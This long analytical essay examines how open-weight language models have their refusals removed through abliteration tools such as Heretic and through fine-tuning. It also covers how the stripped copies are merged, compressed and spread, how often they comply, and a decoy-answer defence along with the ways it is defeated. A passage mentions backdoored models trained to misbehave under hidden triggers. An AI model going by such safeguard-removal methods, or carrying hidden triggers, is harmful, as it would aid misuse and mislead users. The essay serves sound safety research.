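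Copy protection and AI safeguards differ most in the kind of loss they guard against. A publisher loses many small sums, and it can tolerate losing 5% of its sales because it still earns the other 95%. The film industry could tolerate DeCSS for this reason. Some misuse of AI, such as fraud or harassment, also consists of many small harms, so the comparison is reasonable there. But if the worry is that a model will help someone kill thousands of people, the honest majority does not make up for the one user who succeeds, and a safeguard that keeps out 95% of would-be users may still let that one through.

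Rare harms are also much harder to measure. Volckmann could estimate the value of delay because he had data on 86 games, with crack dates for the ones that were cracked and rough sales figures. A developer who wants to know how three months of delay would change the risk of a mass poisoning has no such data, and has to rely on judgment about who would attempt one and how much the model would help them.

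## How modified models are made, repackaged and spread

Misuse is hard to measure, but most modified models are public. Their makers post them under account names and often explain how they made them. Several research groups have used this information to trace models from the first edit to the applications that run on them.

### What producers can reuse

Besides finished weights, people share small add-on files, training datasets and the programs that do the tampering. Some of these also save work on later models.

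| Shared item | Work that someone does once | Help with the developer's next release |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Tampering with one model | Almost none |
| Add-on file | Fine-tuning one model | None, because the file fits only that model's weights |
| Training dataset | Collecting or writing the examples | Yes, though someone must run the fine-tuning again |
| Tool | Writing the program | Yes, often with few changes |

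The best evidence on reuse comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which collected 17,104 language models from Hugging Face and classified 11,598 of them as "uncensored". Many makers describe their models vaguely, so the researchers mapped how models and datasets derive from one another and trained a classifier that partly relies on these links. For example, fine-tuning on a dataset full of harmful answers is a strong hint that a model is uncensored, even if its maker mentions nothing else. On models whose status the researchers already knew, the classifier was right about 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a keyword search.

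Modified weights don't affect the developer's next model, but people reuse them by merging, which combines the weights of several models into one without any training. Lin and colleagues found 744 merges that included at least one uncensored model. In a small test, 12 merged models answered 66% of harmful requests, compared with 62% for the models they came from, so merging preserved their compliance. Merging therefore lets a producer combine a compliant model with one that reasons better, though usually only if both have the same internal design.

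Add-on files like the one Volkov made for Llama 3 come from a cheap kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of extra weights. This method has almost replaced full retraining. Of the 562 uncensored models whose makers described their training method, 523 used one that changes only a small part of the weights.

A dataset lasts longer than a modified model because it is only text, and any model can train on it. Lin and colleagues counted 719 datasets used to make 637 models. On average, each dataset was used in about five models, and the most popular was used in 87. Some datasets contain harmful answers, and others are ordinary training data with the refusals removed. The makers of at least 11 datasets of harmful text said an uncensored model wrote them, so one modified model can supply training data for the next.

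Tools spread the same way. The makers of 180 abliterated models credited a script, but they named only six different scripts in total. The researchers also found 32 posts about uncensored models on three underground forums. Most advertised a service, but about a dozen explained how to build a home-made substitute for the criminal chatbots sold there.

### Heretic and the cost of the next model

Heretic, the free program that the *Financial Times* journalists used on Llama 3.3, automates abliteration with one command. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released it in late 2025. According to 10a Labs, a producer previously had to load a model's weights, find the refusal directions and edit them by hand in code, which took a working knowledge of how language models are built.

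10a Labs measured the supply of modified models by searching Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and going through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. The search found 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages on the hub that hold a model's or dataset's files. GPT-5 sorted the candidates and rejected 30% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 consisted of 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets. GPT-5 went through the candidates only once and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

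Producers published about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The survey contains no Heretic models from October 2025 and 132 from November, more than half of that month's originals. Heretic's share was 54% in early 2026.

Heretic probably did not cause the whole rise from 89 to 338 models a month. If it accounted for 54% of the 338, other methods produced about 155 a month, well above the old average. This is partly because the old average goes back to January 2024, when fewer people were modifying models. The survey also misses models deleted before it was done, which probably lowers the counts for older months more than for recent ones. But 10a Labs could not identify the technique behind 21% of the originals, and for another 17% it knew only that the maker had used abliteration. Some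 of the 155 may therefore be unlabelled Heretic models.

The number of producers also rose, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Heretic's users published 4.6 models each on average, about twice as many as people who used a common form of fine-tuning, and fewer of them stopped after one. One producer used Heretic on 72 model families in 79 days.

The Irish Times reported Weidmann's own count of more than 3,500 models made with Heretic. The 10a Labs data imply only about 820 Heretic originals by early March 2026, at least a month before he gave that figure. There are on average 2.4 repackaged copies for each original, so if he also counted those, 820 originals would already amount to about 2,800 repositories. His figure is therefore plausible as a number of repositories but less plausible as a number of separate modifications.

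If Weidmann did remove Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release, as he claims, the tool carried over to a new generation of models with hardly any extra work. The earlier calculation charged the whole cost of tampering to one model. With a tool, the cost of writing it is spread over every model that people use it on:

cost per modified model = T/m + r

Here T is the cost of writing the tool, m is the number of models and r is the cost of running the tool once. Suppose, for illustration, that writing Heretic took 500 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour. T would be $50,000, or about $14 for each of 3,500 models, and r might be a few dollars. If a safeguard defeated the tool, somebody would have to pay part of T again to update it. But if they then shared the updated tool, removing the same safeguard from other models would cost little more than r.

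### How often modified models comply

A maker can call a model "uncensored" without having done a good job. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 modified models that run on high-end home hardware and 5 unmodified ones. He gave each of them 50 unsafe requests, covering subjects such as fraud, disinformation and dangerous instructions, and had GPT-5 judge the answers. On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-5 agreed with his own verdict on whether the model had complied 99.7% of the time. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier preprint.)

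The two groups consist of different models, so these are not before-and-after figures. One of the five unmodified models, from DeepSeek, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged only about 14%. Sokhansanj also picked the 20 modified models by family, size and recency instead of at random. Still, the gap is too large for these choices to explain. The unmodified models complied with almost none of the requests for harmful instructions, and the modified models complied with more than 75%. Larger models did not comply more often than smaller ones, and only about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense.

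Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with 55 harmful requests. The 84 uncensored models answered 69% of them, and the 22 ordinary models answered 23%. The method was cruder because it counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. For terrorism-related requests, *Guardrails Under Test* reports an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on abliterated models in a pilot benchmark.

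The typical modified model still refuses a fair number of requests, but this offers limited protection because users can choose the most compliant one. Sokhansanj's most compliant model, a merge, answered nearly everything.

In April 2026, NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, brought uncensored models to Capitol Hill and let members of the US Congress type in their own questions. The chair of the House Homeland Security Committee asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. This demonstration and the other tests mainly measured whether models were willing to answer, so they are weak evidence on whether the answers would help a criminal.

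Producers do not seem loyal to any developer. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new modified models in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability. The share of uncensored repositories based on Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards are harder to remove, but a lack of interest in Phi would also explain the decline.

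### Who repackages the models

Modified models are mostly made and repackaged by different people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 repackagers on Hugging Face, and only 24% of the producers also repackaged. The researchers saw no sign of coordination between the two groups. Compression is largely mechanical, and a repackager can run the same routine on any model of a supported type, whatever the model does. One of the biggest repackagers, a student, has converted more than 26,000 models, and the modified ones among them are more or less incidental.

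Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 copies, and the largest alone made 36%. That account takes public requests, so anyone interested in a producer's uploaded model can ask it for a compressed version. The other thousand or so repackagers averaged about four copies each.

10a Labs reports an average of 2.4 copies per original (8,164 copies of 3,471 originals), but the copies are spread very unevenly. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. The other originals average fewer than two, and a single model commissioned by the company Venice.ai accounts for 73 copies, so many originals may have none. 10a Labs argues that copying keeps modified models available, but the evidence for this is weak except for popular models, where it is good.

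Compression does not seem to restore a model's refusals. Lin and colleagues tested 12 compressed models and the versions that repackagers had made them from. The compressed models answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the versions they were made from. With so few models, that difference could easily be chance.

Copies also spread to other hubs. The same researchers searched five smaller hubs for the models they had identified on Hugging Face and found 3,826 of them, about a third. Most were on OpenCSG and ModelScope. Smaller hubs often copy models from Hugging Face to attract users, so a modified model can appear there even if its producer never uploaded it there.

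It is harder to tell how much people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that quantized versions made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which suggests that repackagers mostly produce files that few people want. But he also attributes 21.5% of all downloads to a single account, the largest repackager in the 10a Labs survey. The two figures cannot both be right for the whole collection. The 10.1% probably excludes the third of repositories where the level of quantization was unclear.

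Figures for Hugging Face as a whole also suggest that compressed copies are popular. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an anonymous study of 2.2 billion downloads, ranks developers by downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The top account, with 16.4% of those downloads, publishes compressed versions of other developers' models. Repackaging is a normal part of how people get open-weight models, and it helps modified models spread as it does any others.

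### From models to applications

10a Labs also looked for applications that run on modified models. It searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, and narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 projects that use or recommend a modified model. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document-processing programs 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous.

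Two security professionals read through the projects that Lin and colleagues had found on GitHub and confirmed that 229 used uncensored models. They judged that most had benign purposes and that 14, about 6%, were malicious. Of the 14, 11 were for role-play and 3 for storytelling, all of a kind the researchers class as "not safe for work", and one was a chatbot that imitates Hitler. The gap between this 6% and the 25% in the 10a Labs survey probably reflects different definitions, the survey's later date, and its use of a language model instead of human readers. Neither figure is very reliable.

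Most of the 1,643 projects also look small. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and these projects average about seven stars each, or about 11,600 in total. More than a third of those stars belong to 109 projects built on one producer's models.

The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before Heretic multiplied the supply of models. 10a Labs connects this faster growth with the development of Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the projects, and a direct download from Hugging Face appears in 14%. Thirty percent of the projects (499) use Dolphin, a long-running family of modified models by one developer. Many of these also mention Ollama, because its library includes Dolphin.

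This pattern arises because an application developer needs only one model that works. Dolphin can be installed with a single command, while a newly uploaded model may exist only in a format that needs expensive hardware and some technical knowledge. When thousands of modified models already exist, another adds very little to that developer's choices, but an easier installer helps every developer.

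The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. Many things besides Ollama changed in mid-2025, and the search may have favoured well-known models. 10a Labs found projects partly by searching for 59 model names, which would miss a project that relied on an obscure model. But the order of events counts against the idea that more uploads caused more applications.

Lin and colleagues traced one path from the original models to a commercial service. Mistral AI and Meta each released an open-weight model. Dolphin's developer modified both, and another account compressed the modified models. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, then ran the compressed files under new names, apparently to hide where they came from. The service had over 14,000 active users, and its cheapest subscription cost $19.99 a month. Journalists had reported that some of its role-play prompts described child sexual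 abuse. Users of a service like this don't have to install anything, and neither do users of the 110 projects in the 10a Labs survey that mention Telegram, a messaging app where people can send messages to a modified model.

### Why the totals differ

Published counts of modified models range from a few thousand to about 12,000. The lowest figure below comes from the NPR story that WXXI News carried.

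| Source | Data up to | What the count includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | "Uncensored" models, including compressed copies and models that never had safeguards | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that matched keywords, including compressed copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories published since January 2024, including copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
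| NPR | 2026 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | over 6,000 |

Much of the difference comes from compressed copies of other models, which account for 8,647 of the models that Lin and colleagues counted. Without them, about 2,950 remain, not far from the 3,471 originals and 547 merges in the 10a Labs survey. Figures of this size are a better measure of how often people have tampered with a model. Even the largest count is well under 1% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face.

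Lin and colleagues call any model "uncensored" if it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not someone removed them. The model in their study with more than 19 million downloads, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is the developer's own unmodified release and never had safeguards. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are original releases by Mistral AI or EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and these seven account for about 40% of all downloads in the study. Modified models therefore have far fewer downloads than the headline figures suggest.

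Sokhansanj included "roleplay" among his keywords, so he probably counted some models that people had trained for fiction without removing their safeguards. The 10a Labs count excludes models from before January 2024. All of the counts miss models that had disappeared by the time researchers looked.

People often connect the figure of over 6,000 with NCITE. NPR credits the centre with finding that abliterated models outnumber those modified by other methods, but it is less clear that the count is also NCITE's. The finding fits the arrival of Heretic. Lin and colleagues' data, which end before Heretic's release, include 548 models made by abliteration and 1,620 made by training or fine-tuning.

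Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models on the hub were tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. That is about half the 10a Labs total from four months earlier, but it does not show that the number has fallen, because a count by tags finds only models whose makers used those tags.

### Why downloads are not users

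Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the models he found. That is close to the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen. The figure is not even a rough guide to how many people downloaded the models.

One person can account for many downloads. Someone who rents computers in the cloud may download the same model every time they start a new one. Software also downloads models repeatedly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, which automatically downloads a small model as part of its own testing. Hugging Face gave that study a cleaned record that counts at most one download per user, per model, per day, but a person who fetched the same model every day for a month would still count 30 times. Hugging Face's published figures are less precise.

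Average download counts are misleading too. The models that Lin and colleagues found averaged 15,461 downloads, but fewer than 8% had more than 10,000. Across all of Hugging Face, more than half of the models have under 200 downloads each, and together they account for only 2.4% of all downloads. A large share of the modified models in these surveys may have had hardly any users.

Other errors make the figures too low. Hugging Face had no download figures for 837 of Sokhansanj's repositories, and its counts omit Ollama's own library, other hubs, and files that people share directly. One download can also serve many people if someone puts the model behind a website. Muah.AI, for example, could have served its 14,000 users after downloading two files. Sokhansanj thought that hosting made little difference, because only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models,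 was uncensored. But Lin and colleagues found 52 websites that ran uncensored models on their own.

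## What later users still have to supply

Downloading a modified model takes a later user little money or effort, but using it takes more than the file. The earlier calculation represented everything later users must do for themselves as one small cost, c, and assumed that everyone could meet it. That assumption is fair for a novelist with a laptop, but poor for someone who wants the most capable open-weight model to guide them through a dangerous procedure.

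### Memory and machines

A computer that runs a model has to store all of its weights, and the space they need depends on their number and precision:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Real files are slightly larger than the formula gives. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, lists 55.6 gigabytes for a 16-bit copy of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, compared with 54 from the formula. The computer also needs some working memory for the conversation.

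| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | Almost any laptop |
| Small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Many laptops |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | One high-end home graphics card |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 377 GB | A server with several graphics processors |
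| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Several such servers |

In a survey by 10a Labs, 41% of the modified models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. An ordinary laptop can run models of that size. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which come close to the best proprietary systems, are at least a hundred times larger.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, of which only 104 billion are active at a time. This reduces the computation needed for each word but not the storage, because different words use different weights. A user could keep the whole model on a disk and read in the active weights as needed. At 4 bits per weight, these take up 52 gigabytes, and a fast home drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each word fragment could take more than 7 seconds. A 500-word answer would then take well over an hour, and much longer if the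 model first reasoned at length. This is a rough upper estimate, but it suggests that speed is a bigger obstacle for home users than storing the model.

Renting processors removes most of the obstacle. GLM-5.2 at 4 bits needs at least five data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost $10 an hour at an assumed price of $2 per processor. Kimi K3 needs at least 18, or $36 an hour. Twenty people sharing those 18 would each pay $1.80 an hour. Someone in the group would still need to know how to spread a model over 18 processors, which is much harder than installing a small model with one command.

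A hosted service takes over that work too. *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) bases its cost figures on the November 2025 prices of DeepInfra, a hosting company whose models included one with a trillion parameters. An operator can sell a modified model the same way. Venice.ai, for example, charges $0.20 per million word fragments of input for one of its uncensored models. But the customer loses the privacy of a local copy, because the operator can read requests, and the operator can also close accounts.

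### Compliance and useful answers

A modified copy is most useful to someone whose request the original model could have answered well but refused. Removing refusals is enough for a novelist who wants a brutal murder scene. Someone who asks for a procedure the model never learned may also get an answer, but the model will have made it up. If the producer fine-tuned the model on that subject, later users get the producer's expertise with the file.

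Sokhansanj's finding that modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests therefore measures their willingness. Young cites an experiment in which removing refusal raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, modified programming models agreed to plant vulnerabilities in code, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

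In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) of Microsoft measured how accurate modified models' answers were, as a baseline for a defence he was testing. He removed the refusals of eight open-weight models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, gave them hazardous chemistry and biology requests, and had GPT-4.1 check the critical details of each answer. An answer had a "fatal flaw" if the procedure would fail and a layperson would not know why. The rate of fatal flaws ranged from 2% for Google's Gemma 4 to 45% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

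An answer can avoid a fatal flaw and still be too vague to use. About 20% of the modified Qwen3-14B's answers had a fatal flaw, but only 15% got every critical detail right. The 15% figure is probably too low, because GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a single reference procedure, and an audit found that about 40% of the details it had marked as missing belonged to a coherent alternative. Even so, the model was willing to answer much more often than it gave a fully usable answer.

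The gap is hard to measure on harmful questions because researchers need to know the right answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless subjects whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics, and then attacking those refusals. The attacks got the models to answer, but the answers were worse. Young quotes accuracy losses of up to 92% in experiments of this kind.

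More capable models seem to lose less of their ability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. The loss shrank as the models improved, and the strongest, Opus 4.6, lost very little under nearly all of the attacks when it reasoned at full length. The jailbreaks were prompts aimed at hosted models, so the result may not carry over to edited weights, but it is a reason not to count on modified models staying incompetent.

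This matters most for novices. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is far from evidence that the models do. Still, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), so open models may soon be able to teach novices whatever closed models could in 2025.

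### What tampering does to a model's abilities

A later user also inherits any damage the producer did to the model. The damage to general knowledge is usually small. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compared six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters before and after removing the direction that governs refusal. Accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions changed by less than a percentage point for five of the models and fell from 74.7% to 72.6% for the largest, Qwen3-32B.

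The losses are larger on harder tests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) made the same kind of edit to four models that reason at length before answering, and tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and difficult puzzles. The edited model scored lower in all but two comparisons, typically losing 5% to 30% of its original score. A model that had answered 60% of the questions correctly would drop to between 42% and 57%.

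Young's earlier *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) explains that mathematics is so sensitive because a small error in one step can spoil all the later ones. If a model gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, it reaches the right answer about 90% of the time. At 97% per step, it does so only about 74% of the time. Errors might compound in the same way over a dangerous procedure with many steps, and a multiple-choice test would not reveal this.

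Aggressive fine-tuning can do much more damage. Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that made 21 open-weight models most harmful, while allowing each to lose at most 10% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. They could make every model highly compliant within that limit. When they dropped the limit, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%, not far above guessing. It still scored as dangerous on the standard measure of harmful answers, but it probably could give a criminal little useful help.

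Later users can choose among many copies, so they don't have to accept a damaged one. Young compared public modified copies with versions he made using an automatic search of 100 attempts per model. Four of the eight public copies refused less often than his best version of the same model. For example, the public copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of harmful prompts, while his refused 14.0%. The average score of those four copies on five tests of ability changed by less than a point.

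His own results were less consistent. One adjusted method cut refusals further on Gemma 4 31B but lowered its average ability by 21.4 points. Someone who downloads a well-regarded copy therefore avoids both the failed attempts and the work of making the successful one. This advantage exists only for popular models, where several people have made modified copies and others have tried them.

### Trusting a stranger's file

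Users can't tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights, so a modified model might contain behaviour that its producer never mentioned. Russinovich cites earlier experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave only under a particular condition, and the behaviour survived later safety training. Other researchers have sometimes worked out the trigger, but that takes skills and equipment that most downloaders lack.

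A producer's reputation offers some protection, but most producers have little track record. In the survey by 10a Labs, 61% had published only one modified model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. A cautious user can stick to those 22. Reputation does not protect against a flaw that the producer doesn't know about, and a developer could add such a flaw on purpose.

### Training a model to fail after tampering

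Most defences are designed to preserve a model's refusals. The method that Russinovich tested is designed to make the model's answers unreliable once an attacker has removed those refusals. Before releasing a model, the developer removes its refusals in private and collects its answers to hazardous requests. The modified model then writes a false version of each answer, with one critical detail wrong and the rest unchanged.

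The developer next trains the original model while a program simulates the removal of refusal. Training tries to reduce a total error with three parts:

total error = decoy error + refusal error + 2 × drift

The decoy error measures how far the model's answers are from the false versions when the simulated attack is switched on. The other two parts apply when the attack is switched off, and penalise the model for refusing less often than before and for changing its answers to harmless requests. In later rounds, the developer attacks the model again, samples its answers, and trains it to prefer flawed answers over usable ones.

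Russinovich tested the effect of the simulated attack in a harmless experiment, training Qwen3-14B to produce a fixed marker phrase in response to certain prompts. When training included the simulated attack, the model produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before a real attack and 99.98% afterward. With ordinary training, the figures were 78.31% before the attack and 0.14% afterward.

The full method succeeded on seven of the eight models. To succeed, a model had to refuse hazardous requests before an attack, give fatally flawed answers to them at least 40% of the time after one, and stay about as useful for harmless work. For those seven, 51% to 90% of the answers to hazardous requests after an attack had fatal flaws, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for modified copies without the defence. The eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20%.

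| Model | Flawed answers after attack, with the defence | Flawed answers after attack, without it | Requests with a fully correct answer rebuilt from 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 19% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 2% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73% | 45% | Not measurable |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65% | 7% | 38%, a doubtful figure |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 62% | 6% | Not measurable |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 10% | Not measurable |
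| Qwen3.5-27B | 51% | 13% | 63% |

The last column shows the results of an attack that samples many answers to the same request and keeps the most common value for each detail. This works when the correct value recurs and the false ones vary. The attack defeated the defence on most requests to Qwen3.5-27B but on very few to Qwen3-14B, which tended to repeat the same false values. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 24 requests per model.

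The size of the effect is also uncertain because another language model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers. A specialist who judged 154 of the same cases without seeing GPT-4.1's verdicts confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws it had reported but also found many it had missed. Recalculating the results from the specialist's judgments roughly halved the estimated gains, though they remained positive on the models the specialist had checked.

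### Whether the flaw or the repair spreads

Sharing helps the defender here, at least at first. The producer removes refusal once, and every later user receives the model's unreliable answers along with its willingness to give them. The producer may not notice that the answers are unreliable. An automatic compliance test rated the attacked models nearly 100% successful, and Heretic, the program behind many recent modified models, searches for edits that reduce refusals without changing harmless answers much. Neither checks whether a dangerous answer is true.

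Each later user would have to check every critical detail, which brings back some of the work that sharing removes. A user who samples 64 answers must also do so again for each new question. On Qwen3-14B, no method of choosing among four answers without outside knowledge succeeded on more than 18% of requests. Warning people about the defence would not help much either, because they would know that most answers are wrong but not which ones.

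Later users may not each have to repair the model, because one person could do it and publish the result for everyone, as happens with the original removal of refusal. Russinovich tested such a repair by fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3-14B on 100 answers from a public modified model of another family. The rate of fatal flaws fell from 83% to 30%, compared with 20% for a modified copy that never had the defence.

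But the repair only passed on what the other model knew. When Russinovich used deliberately false versions of 80 of those answers, the flaw rate was 87%, slightly higher than before the repair. The false answers also ruined an undefended copy, raising its flaw rate from 20% to 84%. Someone who can't tell true answers from false ones can't tell whether a repair has worked, and neither can the people who download it. Fine-tuning on correct but harmless material reduced fatal flaws to 42%, but mostly by making the answers vaguer. The share of critical details that were right stayed at about 16%.

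This suggests that the defence is most useful for a model well ahead of every modified model already in circulation. An attacker can learn from a comparable modified model or simply use it instead, but has no good source for the repair if none exists. The evidence comes from experiments on a single model, and Russinovich did not test every way of combining several models' answers.

Some ways around the defence require no repair. It fails if an undefended version of the same model is public, so it can't protect models that developers have already released. It also does nothing against jailbreaks, because the false answers appear only after someone edits the weights. On the defended Qwen3-14B, known jailbreak prompts reduced refusals to 1.7%, and only 19% of the answers had fatal flaws, about the same as without the defence. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found a similar weakness in safeguards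 meant to resist fine-tuning. On three small open-weight models, manipulating the prompts or the internal activations greatly increased harmful answers without any training.

A modified copy of a defended model could also give innocent users confident falsehoods. The false answers are not always safe. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models might have made the procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and thinks a release would need a warning to users of modified copies. That warning would also reach attackers, who might then use a different model.

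### Who gains most

Users gain most from someone else's attack when they can judge an answer by reading it. A fraudster who wants a convincing message, or a person who wants abusive or sexual text, needs no specialist expertise, and a model small enough for a laptop may write it well enough. Even the defence that falsifies answers had little effect on requests for persuasion, which involve no procedure to falsify. Hackers can often test the code they get by running it, though a small model can handle fewer of their requests.

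A would-be poisoner without training gains less, because they need a more capable model, correct details throughout, and some way to notice mistakes before acting on them. A trained chemist could notice the mistakes but needs less help. Among people planning serious harm, someone in between probably gains most: a person who can spot a bad answer but couldn't work out a good one alone, and who can afford to rent the machines for a large model.

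## Whose budget sets the bar

When people share modified models, a developer deciding how hard a safeguard must be to remove has to consider whoever publishes the modified copy. Planning against the best-resourced attacker anywhere is more realistic than planning against a lone amateur, but it assumes several things about that attacker that are often false. The common argument for it is that someone with an enormous budget will break the safeguard and everyone will get the result.

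### An exchange about attack budgets

In May 2024 Domenic Rosati, a doctoral researcher in AI safety at Dalhousie University, described a research programme on the online forum LessWrong. He called its goal "training-time domain authorization". A developer chooses a domain of harmful work, sets a limit on the harmful behaviour it can accept there, and prepares the model before release so that further training can't push it past that limit, or can do so only at great expense.

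A commenter asked Rosati which attack budget he was imagining. Rosati's experiments had used a single pass through 10,000 training examples, which the commenter called tiny next to pre-training. If each example contained 500 word fragments, the simulated attacker processed 5 million. Casper and colleagues describe pre-training datasets of trillions of fragments, at least 200,000 times as many.

The commenter then suggested two much larger budgets. The open-source community's budget for stripping refusals from chat models could be at least $1 million and maybe much more. The budget of China or a large terrorist group would probably be 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch, or $3 million to $30 million for a model that cost $300 million to train. The commenter had thought about how to stop the second kind of attacker and saw no promising way to do it, even by making a model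 hard to fine-tune for any purpose.

Rosati agreed that this was a critical point and admitted that he had no particular budget in mind. He called the attacks in his paper "baby" sized. He accepted that such a defence would not stop groups rich enough to train their own model, but thought it would still be valuable against anyone who could not afford to. He imagined a future in which models cost billions of dollars and governments can trace the computing power used in large training runs. Nobody could then train a model from scratch in secret, so tampering with a published one would be the main route left. In that case, a defence that cost almost as much to break as a new model costs to train would be very useful.

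Other researchers had aimed at the same upper limit. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them* describes an early experiment with a "self-destructing model", which worked well on its intended task but did little better than a model with random weights when retrained for a harmful one. An attacker would therefore gain little by starting from the published weights instead of training from scratch. The researchers showed this only in a restricted setting and called the work extremely nascent.

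The commenter's figures are rough guesses, given without a calculation. For cheaper models they are also closer together than they look, since $1 million is already 10% of the cost of a model that took $10 million to train. A bigger problem is that the commenter and Rosati distinguish attackers by wealth without considering what they do with the modified model. Rosati replies that a defence is worth having at any budget below the cost of training from scratch. That is right if every attacker works alone, but a safeguard that costs $100,000 to break gives little protection against people with $1,000 if someone with $200,000 is willing to publish a modified copy. In this respect, the open-source community is much the more worrying of the commenter's two attackers, although it is poorer, because its members routinely publish their work. An intelligence agency that spent $30 million on a modified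 model would probably keep it secret.

### Best-shot public goods

A public good is something everyone can use once it exists, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. In the standard theory, the amount available is the sum of what each person contributes. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that other rules are common. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution decides the result, as when each household maintains its own stretch of a flood wall. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories are looking for the same cure, for example, patients benefit only from the one that finds it.

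With contributions x₁, x₂ and so on, the three rules are:

standard public good = x₁ + x₂ + … 

weakest link = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …

best shot = the largest of x₁, x₂, …

A published modified model is a best-shot public good for the people who want it. It may be a public harm to everyone else, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 to remove. Ten people who each spend $10,000 on separate attempts may all fail, despite spending $100,000 in total, while one person who spends $50,000 removes it for everyone. This is why the richest attacker seems so important.

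The rule fits a single training run better than it fits the work of inventing an attack. People who experiment with tampering often publish what they learn, and even a published failure can save the next person money, so to that extent their contributions add up. The 1,055 producers that 10a Labs counted could reach the commenter's $1 million if each spent about $1,000 on experiments, which is not much for a two-year hobby. That makes $1 million a believable figure for the community's total effort, even if hardly any member could spend that much alone.

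If several companies publish models of similar ability, someone who wants a modified one can pick whichever has the weakest safeguards. The public therefore gets roughly the protection of the least durable model in the group. A company that spends heavily on a better safeguard may add almost nothing to that protection until its competitors do the same.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

If only the largest contribution counts, everyone has a reason to let someone else make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players moving in turn. Theory predicted the most free riding under this best-shot rule and the least under the weakest-link rule, where only the smallest contribution counts. The players' behaviour strongly confirmed both predictions.

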